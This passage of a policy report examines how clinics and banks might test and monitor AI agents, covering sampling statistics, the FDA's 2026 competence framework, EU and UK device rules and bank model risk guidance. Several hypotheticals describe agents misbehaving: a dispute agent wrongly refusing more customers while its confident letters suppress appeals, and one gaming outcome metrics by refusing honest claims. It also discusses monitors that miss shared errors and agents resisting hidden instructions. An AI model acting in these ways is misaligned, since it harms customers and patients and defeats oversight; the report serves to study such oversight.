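Banks often use the population stability index to measure changes in the mix of cases. The index is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) across groups of cases, where e is a group's share during testing and a is its share now. Suppose patients over 80 made up 10% of the renewal agent's test cases and now make up 20% of its requests. The index is 0.1 × ln(2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. Many banks treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so a doubling in the share of the oldest and probably most fragile patients would not trigger an alert. A clinic needs to choose its groups and thresholds according to how dangerous a change would be for patients.

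Experts have to review a sample of live cases to measure how often the agent is wrong about today's patients, because re-testing and drift measures don't show this. The FDA's paper suggests using independent clinicians. The clinic can also log reversed actions, such as prescriptions that staff cancelled or pharmacists questioned. The log takes almost no work to keep, but it contains only the errors that somebody caught. Babic and colleagues compare this kind of gap to the one in crime statistics, which count arrests rather than offences. IMDRF warns that over-reliance may develop over time and not show in testing or early use, so the clinic has to keep testing its reviewers with planted errors after release.

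Automated monitors can check every trace. A fixed rule can hold any 90-day prescription for lisinopril when the last potassium result is too old. A second language model can look for less predictable faults, and the FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could take on some monitoring. But a second model can raise many false alarms. Suppose the clinic handles 200 renewals a day, one of which is wrong, and the model catches 90% of wrong renewals but also flags 5% of correct ones. Staff would get about 11 alerts a day, of which one in 12 would be real, a worse ratio than the sepsis model's. The second model may also miss the same errors the agent misses, especially if both come from the same supplier.

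### How many patients a doubled error rate affects

Suppose the renewal agent's error rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, perhaps because its supplier has updated the model. In 2,000 reviewed renewals, reviewers would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If the clinic raises an alarm at 16 or more errors, it has about an 84% chance of detecting the increase and about a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With a much smaller sample, the clinic could not reliably tell the two rates apart.

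The table shows what happens while the clinic, which handles 200 renewals a day, collects 2,000 reviews. It assumes that the reviews begin on the day the rate rises and that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| Share of renewals reviewed | Working days needed | Renewals in that time | Wrong renewals at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 5% | 200 | 40,000 | 400 |

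The last two rows match the share of renewals that doctors would review in the final phase of Doctronic's agreement with Utah. About half the wrong renewals would have happened even at the old error rate. If reviewers recognise only 80% of errors, the clinic needs 2,500 reviews instead of 2,000, and all the other figures rise by a quarter.

A busier clinic would notice the problem sooner, but no fewer patients would be affected. With 2,000 renewals a day and a 10% sample, it would have its 2,000 reviews after ten days, by which time 200 patients would again have received a wrong renewal. The number of patients affected depends on the share of renewals reviewed, not on how many the agent handles.

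The clinic can save some time by keeping a running total, called a cumulative sum chart, instead of waiting for each batch of 2,000. It adds 1 for each error and subtracts about 1/138 for each correct renewal, never letting the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level. If the level is set to give about as many false alarms as the batches do, the clinic would notice the doubled error rate after roughly 1,700 reviews on average, compared with about 2,300 for batches.

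Choosing which cases to review can save far more. Suppose all the extra errors fall on patients with kidney disease, who make 5% of the requests. Their error rate has then risen from 0.5% to 10.5%. If the clinic reviews every one of their renewals, it will have seen 50 after five days and will have about a 90% chance of finding at least three errors. Finding that many would be very unlikely at the old rate. The clinic still needs the random sample for groups that nobody thought to watch.

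### Faster signals in finance

A bank finds some errors overnight by comparing its ledger with the card network's records. If the dispute agent credits a customer twice, the second $80 credit appears as an unexplained difference. Merchants who lose money through a bad chargeback have a reason to contest it. The bank can also track its losses in dollars and notice when they rise, whereas a clinic has no comparable daily measure of harm to patients.

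These signals are much better at detecting money the bank has wrongly paid out than money it has wrongly kept. Suppose the dispute agent wrongly refuses 100 customers a month, and 20 of them appeal and win. After an update, it wrongly refuses 200, but its letters now sound so certain that only 16 appeal and win. The bank sees successful appeals fall by a fifth, even though wrongful refusals have doubled. To detect this, the bank has to reopen a random sample of refusals and have staff investigate them without seeing the agent's decision.

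Missed money laundering is even harder to find because nobody complains when an agent wrongly closes an alert. The launderer benefits, and the victims of the original crime usually have no connection with the bank. If ten of the 10,000 alerts an agent closed last month involved laundering, a random review of 500 would include none of them about 60% of the time. The bank can also test the agent with invented cases, but only for laundering patterns it already knows. It may not learn of a missed case until a police investigation years later, if at all.

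A quick signal can also mislead, as the Chinese lender's five-day gain from upgrading its AI callers did.

### Accepting more uncertainty before release

In its August discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. It left open whether this would need new legal powers. The idea is older than generative AI. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) cites existing FDA guidance under which data collected after release may settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but she writes that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

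The FDA is trying something similar on a small scale. In its TEMPO pilot, companies collect real-world data while exempt from the authorisation usually required before release. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

Innolitics argues most forcefully for accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. A study before release measures one version of a device in one population, months before launch. Monitoring follows the version people use and can catch failures nobody predicted. The cost of early studies can also bankrupt a company before it sells anything, leaving patients without a product that might have helped them. The sepsis model and the trials of obsolete chatbots support the point about the limits of a single early study. The FDA also observed in 2025, as Medical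 Device Network reported, that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions.

Innolitics has a stake in the answer because it designs tests and writes FDA applications for device makers. In its article, it praises the exchange partly because it would turn an upfront expense into a running cost. Manufacturers could also benefit by selling sooner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, asked the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to scale its demands with risk and link them to suitable controls after release.

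But some of the same industry resists monitoring requirements. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, the trade group AdvaMed opposed prescriptive new requirements, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that models that don't change on their own may not need monitoring. The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, partly because rural hospitals lack the staff, and this would also save hospitals money. In 2026, provider groups again asked the FDA to hold developers responsible (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

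Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has left open how to divide this work. If each group got what it wanted, manufacturers would collect less evidence before release and nobody would have a firm duty to collect more afterwards. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well but "that's not always happening".

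The main argument against relying on monitoring in place of testing before release is that patients bear the risk of errors not yet found. If an agent makes 20 errors in 2,000 simulated prescription renewals, nobody takes the wrong tablets. If the clinic instead finds 20 errors by reviewing live renewals afterwards, those errors have already exposed 20 patients, or about 200 if it reviews only a tenth of the renewals. Many of these patients would not know that their renewals were being used to test the agent.

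The missing reports in Ren and colleagues' study suggest that monitoring can also fail. The median time to a recall, 458 days, is counted from authorisation rather than from the first error, so it doesn't show how long any fault lasted. But an agent that renewed 200 prescriptions every working day would handle more than 60,000 in that time. The study also gives some support for gathering evidence before release. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference became much smaller and uncertain after adjustment for other features of the devices, so it doesn't prove that the studies prevented recalls.

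A drug can stay on the market for years after a trial finds no benefit. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. Software is easier to withdraw than a drug because a supplier can switch it off everywhere within minutes, but harder when a clinic has moved its renewal staff to other work and depends on the agent. If the remaining staff can handle only 50 of the 200 daily requests, the backlog will grow by 150 a day.

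The exchange therefore makes sense only for actions whose errors can be found in time to reverse them, and only if the institution can stop the agent at once and manage without it. The dispute agent's credits below $50 come close to meeting these conditions, because the bank finds many errors within days and can reverse the entries or bear the loss. Its refusals don't meet them unless staff reinvestigate a sample. Lisinopril renewals could meet them if a pharmacist reviewed each one before the patient collected the tablets, though the clinic would then save less work. Blood thinner renewals are poorly suited to the exchange, because a patient may bleed before reviewers see a monthly sample.

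A clinic can test its stop mechanism by switching the agent off during a normal working day, timing how long prescriptions keep going out and observing how staff handle the queue. It can also release the agent in stages, with error limits set beforehand, so that fewer people are exposed while the risks are still uncertain.

Current rules alone would not ensure these conditions. Lenz explains that the FDA's quality regulation requires new checks after release when a device's design changes, but a generative device may get worse without a design change. Monitoring could replace earlier evidence only if the FDA set testing dates, sample sizes and stopping limits in each authorisation, or changed the regulation.

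## What clinical regulators ask for and what has been proposed

The FDA can set testing dates and stopping limits only for products it regulates, and many of the agents that clinics and hospitals use or are considering fall outside its authority.

### Which agents are medical devices

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. Agents that coordinate care, write clinical notes or contact patients may also fall outside its authority, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). But the firm advises companies to consider what their software will realistically do, as well as what they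 claim it does. A scheduling agent would be hard to classify as administrative if it regularly decided whether patients with chest pain could wait to be seen.

Congress has also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's judgement rather than replace it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients doesn't qualify. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the FDA loosened its reading of the exclusion. It had previously treated a single specific recommendation as a reason to regulate software, but it now generally doesn't regulate such software if only one option is clinically appropriate.

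Under the exclusion, the renewal agent might not be a device if it shows a clinician the dose, the date of the last potassium result and the relevant rule, then suggests 30 days' supply. If the clinic lets the agent send the prescription itself, no professional reviews the recommendation and the exclusion no longer applies.

It makes sense to demand more evidence when a clinician is no longer involved. But the exclusion from FDA review depends on whether a clinician can review the recommendation, even if she never does. A company could therefore try to avoid FDA review by adding an approval button that busy clinicians press after two seconds.

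For administrative agents, it is mainly the buyer who asks for evidence. A hospital can write tests into its contract, and can choose them from the Coalition for Health AI's voluntary framework. Insurers can audit a billing agent's claims, but only after the agent submits them. A note-writing agent that leaves out a penicillin allergy could lead the next doctor to prescribe penicillin, yet its developer may never have to show a regulator how often the agent omits such information.

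This gap affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies are staying with administrative tools until the FDA explains what evidence it wants.

### The FDA's grid of autonomy and consequences

The FDA's most detailed account of what it might want is its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which contains 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA says it sets no expectations for evidence in future applications.

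The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is what the function does, from giving information, to directing somebody to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The other is how serious the consequences could be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The amount of evidence would rise along both axes.

Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score gives information without telling anyone to act. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to change an insulin dose, carries much more, even though the software only produces words in all three cases. Among fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

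The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction wouldn't make it less directive. A developer also couldn't rely on the first few messages of a conversation, because a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions.

Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As autonomy increases, fewer people can catch an error, so each error is more likely to cause harm. But neither axis measures how many patients an agent serves or how quickly staff can reverse its actions. An agent that handles 50 strep cases a year and one that handles 500,000 would be placed at the same point on the grid, although a fault in the second could harm far more people before anyone found it.

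Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would expect for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to the three legal classes of device. The renewal agent would be near the autonomous end of one axis, and its place on the other would depend on the drug, but its developer would still not know whether to test 300 cases or 30,000.

### Ten elements of competence

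Because nobody can test every free-text input, the FDA would add a competence assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, to ordinary software testing. The first part is benchmarking outside clinical care. It has ten elements, and a developer would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The table pairs the FDA's elements, as Innolitics describes them, with invented tests for the renewal agent.

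| Element | What testers look for | A test for the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Late referrals, false reassurance, too many or too few referrals | A patient on lisinopril mentions a swollen tongue |
| Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation or hidden instructions; refusing permitted requests | A patient pleads for an opioid |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence when information is disputed or out of date | Two records give different doses |
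| Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions and special groups | The patient also takes potassium tablets |
| Gathering information | Missing questions and conclusions reached too early | The patient could be pregnant but hasn't said so |
| Calculation | Wrong doses or units; implausible values accepted | A potassium result reads 45 instead of 4.5 |
| Communication | Unclear or coercive language; encouraging people to trust it too readily | The patient must understand why she needs a blood test |
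| Robustness | Different results after rewording or repetition | The same request arrives ten times |
| Performance across groups | Worse results for some dialects, accents or levels of literacy | A request contains many spelling mistakes |
| Agentic competence | Unsafe plans, missed tool errors, no human check before irreversible actions | The pharmacy link fails after accepting a prescription |

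The first element penalises both missed cases and false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, an agent that sends all 1,000 to hospital misses nobody but causes 990 unnecessary trips, so it should fail under the FDA's approach.

The last element conflicts with full autonomy. A strict rule would require a person to check every renewal before the patient takes the tablets. The pharmacist who hands over the medicine could serve as the human check, but only if they had the potassium results and enough time to look at them.

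Under the FDA's proposal, developers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Any expert who judges the answers, whether a person or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics, which has long argued for model graders, reads the inclusion of language models as permission to use them. However, even independent graders can share errors.

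Lenz finds a more basic omission, which is that the FDA doesn't explain how to write design requirements for a device with varied outputs and frequent changes. A pass mark should follow from such a requirement, for example "never renew lisinopril for 90 days on an outdated potassium result". The renewal agent's developer can draw on a written protocol, but the developer of an agent that discusses any symptom would have to decide what counts as correct before deciding how often the agent must be correct.

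### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA would add clinical confirmation because a benchmark may not predict performance in patient care. Innolitics lists the five options in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

Retrospective evaluation corresponds to replaying past cases, and shadow deployment to shadow running. Standardised patients are actors trained to present the same case each time, as in medical school exams. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, with or without knowing that the device did the work. The last option is a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial. The FDA says it might not need a prospective study in every case.

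The order is less convincing for agents than for software that only gives advice. A shadow run can't go past the renewal agent's first question to a patient. An actor playing the patient can answer that question, and can withhold a possible pregnancy unless the agent asks about it. Actors can therefore test part of the work that live shadow running can't, but they can't show how the tablets affect patients because they don't take them.

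For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards are very different, because a panel with time to discuss a case will probably catch things that a tired doctor misses at the end of the day. Comparing a device with a median clinician also requires figures on ordinary doctors' errors, which the published results of Utah's pilot do not include.

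The FDA acknowledges that these studies may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness and asks how to set their size. Size matters more than the choice of method, because even a realistic study can miss rare errors if it is small.

### Supplier files, changes and agents

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, but it recognises that the device's maker may know little about the model inside. It therefore suggests voluntary Foundation Model Device Master Files. According to Hall Render, a model developer could file the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures, health-related test results and safeguards. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission.

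In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea of a confidential file to an existing arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules. But a device maker needs to know about a model's failures to test for them, and a confidential file might disclose them to the FDA but not to the device maker or the clinic. The FDA notes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A file also wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

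Device makers can already agree some changes with the FDA beforehand, in a predetermined change control plan. Hall Render sees a tension here, because a maker can't describe an update that its supplier hasn't designed yet. The plan could instead describe the tests that any new model must pass. Arnold & Porter summarise the controls the FDA is considering as ranging from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change. For the renewal agent, a corrected spelling in a message might need only a record, while a replacement model might need stricter control because it could change every decision.

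The FDA asks separately how an agent's autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect pass marks and supervision. An agent could qualify as a device if it controls another device or takes clinically significant action. Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents, so most of the specific testing falls under one of ten elements.

### How the proposal fits the three levels

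Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", the terms manufacturers already use. If she is right, the new terms could cause confusion without adding evidence. However, the two pairs of terms do not match exactly under the narrower definitions used here.

| Part of the proposal | Main level of evidence | What it leaves open for the renewal agent |
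|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software testing, which the proposal supplements | Technical performance | Whether the agent makes good decisions |
| Benchmarking | Analytical validity | How it handles difficulties that the test writers didn't foresee |
| Past cases, shadow running, actors and clinician review | Analytical validity under more realistic conditions | Whether patients fare better or worse |
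| Prospective study | Clinical validity, if it measures outcomes against current care | Rare harms and later versions |

The word "clinical" in "clinical confirmation" could mislead a buyer, because four of the five options mainly show whether the device handles cases correctly. Valid clinical association is not a separate element either, although the element on clinical knowledge tests whether a device follows current guidelines.

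The FDA's more useful additions are proposed tests of behaviour, which would check whether a device stops when it should, keeps to its task under pressure and detects when a tool has failed. IMDRF's 2017 document, which the FDA withdrew in January, relied mostly on measures of accuracy. The proposed tests would cover some of the security and recovery problems that don't fit the three levels well, but they wouldn't show whether the clinic has given the agent suitable permissions or has somebody available to take over.

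### Responses to the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, counted more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that respondents included patients, care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects to the idea of general "competency". It wants developers to test specific tasks for the intended use and to report where a device is reliable and where it isn't. Its examples, which include gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when to refer a patient, closely resemble the FDA's elements, and the FDA would also choose tests according to intended use. The two disagree more about what a pass would mean than about what to test, because the Chamber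 doesn't want anyone to infer that a device has human-like competence.

Task-specific testing is better suited to the renewal agent, whose developer can test each group of permitted drugs, than to a device that answers any medical question.

The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage manufacturers to design around them. It asks for clear criteria with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually with risk. It doesn't want the FDA to treat software as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA is concerned that patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that how directly an answer leads to action matters more, since information to discuss at a later appointment is safer than an instruction to change a dose today. The two points are compatible, because a patient who receives that instruction lacks the expertise to check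 it and has no appointment at which someone else would check it.

The AMA, which represents American doctors, calls for oversight based on risk. Provider groups want developers to bear responsibility because, as Vaidya reports, they consider developers best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is persuasive for the model and the tests of the finished device, but weaker for faults in one clinic's set-up, such as an unread work queue, which the developer may be unable to see.

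Some patient advocates want broader FDA oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. This challenges the principle of intended use, under which the FDA may require no medical evidence for a chatbot if its maker makes no medical claim, even when many people ask it about their symptoms.

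The legal objections are more serious than the dispute over terms. The FDA leaves open whether it already has the authority for what it describes. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing law, but those for monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion between regulators. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices. An agent that prescribes does a licensed professional's work and may also be a device, so a company could have to satisfy both regulators, or could try to persuade each that the other is responsible.

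Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. Meanwhile, it made policy through decisions on individual products. The first few agents it authorises could therefore determine what it requires of later ones.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

The FDA drew its analogy with doctors partly from medical journals. Innolitics lists three papers that the FDA cites, by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a framework for licensing. Freyer and colleagues discuss regulatory barriers to AI agents in health care and consider giving agents more autonomy as the agents show they can work safely.

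Medical students study a set curriculum, pass exams, and treat patients under supervision for years before they practise alone. Licensing boards can later restrict or withdraw a doctor's permission to practise. An equivalent for the renewal agent would include a standard test, a period in which clinicians approve its drafts, a licence for named groups of drugs, and regular retesting. Utah's pilots already use the supervised period, with state waivers in place of a licence.

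This approach is appealing because the evidence would grow with the agent's responsibility. A common exam would also let regulators compare products that now come with different test sets.

The main objection is that exams for people don't test some basic abilities that a model may lack. An examiner who asks a doctor about lisinopril doesn't check whether she can read the date on a blood test, or whether she would give the same answer if the question were reworded, because nearly everyone who knows the pharmacology can do both. A model might answer the pharmacology question correctly but fail at either of these. The Oxford-led trial of medical chatbots found a similar gap between models' exam scores and how well people did when using them.

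Supporters can reply that doctors also need more than an exam to practice independently, and that the FDA's elements include things no medical board would test in a doctor, such as consistency over repeated runs. These points answer much of the objection to a written exam, but supporters must still assume that success on a sample of cases carries over to others. Decades of experience support that assumption for doctors, but very little supports it for agents.

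The pass mark for licensing an agent should probably be higher than for a person. A doctor with a blind spot about one drug interaction affects her own patients, while an agent with the same blind spot could affect patients at every clinic that uses it. Because a new model can change how an agent behaves, the licence would have to name the version and tools. It would also have to hold a company responsible for the agent's errors, since suspension would not penalize the agent itself.

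### The UpDoc clearance

UpDoc makes an agent that follows up with patients between visits. According to Innolitics, on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc device that uses a language model for a narrow task under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the clinical response.

This design greatly reduces what the developer has to prove. If a protocol sets the dose, doctors can check its rules directly, and the same inputs always produce the same dose. Testers can then concentrate on whether the model collects the inputs correctly, for example whether it records a spoken blood sugar reading of 140 as 114, and whether it passes warning signs to a clinician. The renewal agent could work similarly, with a conventional program applying the rules on potassium. But that program couldn't interpret a specialist's letter advising against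 lisinopril, so the developer would have to let the model influence the decision or send every patient with such a letter to a clinician.

The FDA cleared the device through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This process doesn't generally require a trial showing that patients do better. Clearance is therefore good evidence that the FDA accepts this limited arrangement, but much weaker evidence that the device benefits patients.

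The evidence of benefit comes from an earlier randomised trial at Stanford, which Nayak, Vakili and colleagues published in 2023. Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. The trial followed 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. Half used a voice system at home that collected their blood sugar readings and adjusted their insulin according to a clinician's instructions. This group reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. Blood sugar came under control in 13 of the 16 people who used the system and in 4 of the other 16.

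These are large differences in an outcome that matters to patients, and few studies of agents have measured such outcomes. But the trial ended in 2022, so it is stronger evidence for automated insulin adjustment by voice than for the later product. It was also too small to establish safety. Even if none of the 16 users had a dangerous fall in blood sugar, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device, which seems to contradict Innolitics. The FDA's definition of generative AI may explain the difference. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as defining it by its production of "derived synthetic content", including text and audio. A device that uses a language model only to interpret patients' words, and replies from a fixed script, might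 not count as generative AI. Whether UpDoc's device works that way matters for later applicants, because clearance of a scripted system would be a poor precedent for one that composes its own medical advice.

### Rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

EU device law also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the broad US exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the manufacturer's evidence. The version of the renewal agent that only drafts recommendations could therefore need outside assessment in the EU but no review in the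 United States.

The wording of the EU rule fits the autonomous version poorly, because it refers to information that somebody uses to make a decision. Putting an agent in a lower class because it acts on the information itself would make little sense. If the agent could renew blood thinners, there would be a strong case for putting it in class III.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Providers must manage risks, keep automatic logs, allow effective human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Logging and security are particularly relevant to agents. Without a log, for example, a reviewer can't reconstruct how an agent produced a wrong prescription. These obligations were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone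 them to August 2028. Until then, most of the requirements for these devices come from medical device law.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies rules based on an older EU directive. Many software makers can certify their own products in the lowest class, although the agency plans to move some software into higher classes. In its AI Airlock programme, the agency works with manufacturers to determine how to gather evidence for products that don't fit existing rules well. In 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

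Britain counts more kinds of documentation tools as medical devices than the United States appears to. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, but one that only transcribes speech may not be. The distinction is sensible because summarising involves choosing what to leave out. Even so, a tool registered in the lowest device class may get no independent review of how often it omits an allergy.

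IMDRF's April 2026 draft on AI life cycles covers planning, testing and monitoring but leaves gaps for autonomous and generative devices. The FDA's August paper begins to fill those gaps. In the FDA announcement, Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, described the planned approach as a potential model for regulators elsewhere. A manufacturer that wants to sell one renewal agent in all three markets can reuse its test results, but it can't yet assume that all three will classify the agent as a medical device.

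## What financial supervisors ask for

A US bank can decide to deploy the dispute agent without a regulator's approval, though examiners may later ask how it made that decision. Banks have long used a practice called model risk management to make similar decisions about statistical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default.

### How banks validate a model

When a bank builds a model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default, validators first examine its conceptual soundness, which means whether the data, assumptions and method suit the purpose. A model trained only on loans made when interest rates were close to zero may predict defaults poorly for borrowers who pay 8%.

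In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 200 should default. If 300 do, either the model is wrong or conditions have changed, for example because a recession has started. But the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, just as it may never learn whether a customer had told the truth in a claim that the dispute agent refused.

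Validators repeat these checks after release as part of ongoing monitoring. They also confirm that the data still arrive correctly and look at how often staff overrule the model.

In their 2011 guidance, US regulators wanted independent challenge from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a bad model changed. A validator whose bonus depends on the volume of new loans lacks the incentive, and a junior analyst whom the head of lending can ignore lacks the influence.

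| Element of validation | Nearest equivalent in medicine | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Valid clinical association | It also covers the model's design and assumptions |
| Outcomes analysis | Analytical validity, and the accuracy measures in N41's clinical validation | It checks whether predictions came true, and people may not have benefited even if they did |
| Ongoing monitoring | Post-market surveillance; checks on data and code belong to technical performance | The bank watches its own use, so it depends less on complaints reaching a manufacturer |
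| Independent challenge | Review by the FDA or a notified body | The challengers usually work for the bank |

The biggest gap is in the last row. For many devices, an outside body must accept the evidence before anyone can buy the product, while a bank's own staff approve most of its models. Banks also keep their validation reports confidential, so outsiders can't compare them.

Finance also has no element that corresponds to real-world validity. Outcomes analysis might show that merchants rarely overturn the dispute agent's chargebacks, but the agent could achieve this by pursuing only the easiest claims and refusing many honest customers.

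An exception to the lack of prior approval comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. Under its standards, a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it uses its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. The committee also sets a test for these models. Each model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, which is two or three days in 250. Up to four such days bring no penalty, five or more raise the bank's capital requirement, and at ten, supervisors presume that the model is flawed. A perfectly accurate model has about an 11% chance of having five or more such days, so the committee has accepted some false alarms to catch bad models.

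Few tests of agents have pass marks and consequences as clear as those for capital models. But supervisors approve capital models to keep banks solvent, and a bank can wrongly refuse thousands of $80 claims without endangering its solvency.

Model risk management has one advantage over device regulation because supervisors expect the institution using a model to know whether it works there. US guidance covers validating products that banks buy from vendors, while device law puts most of the burden on the manufacturer.

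### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. They are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, also replaces a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering.

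The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, and calls for banks to match their effort to the risk. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The dispute agent might have fallen outside it anyway, because the OCC defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and the agent's main output is a series of actions. This splits the bank's system awkwardly, because the guidance covers any statistical fraud score the agent consults before refusing a claim but not the refusal itself.

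The exclusion doesn't free a bank from managing its agents. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to address the risks even if regulators find definitive guidance impractical. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests testing whether a bank has done so by asking if it could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first".

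In its April news release, the OCC (2026) said the three agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have issued that request by early December. In May, lawyers at Goodwin took an OCC risk report as a sign that guidance on governing AI was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). The document that followed in November was for examiners.

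### The Comptroller's framework for examiners

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) introduces a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence". Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses this term for everything it previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer-service chatbots. Elsewhere, the term usually means AI far more capable than people. The agency disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the framework.

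The OCC's framework isn't binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) still describes it as a useful guide to what examiners may ask. A bank that knows the likely questions will probably prepare answers, so the framework could influence what banks do.

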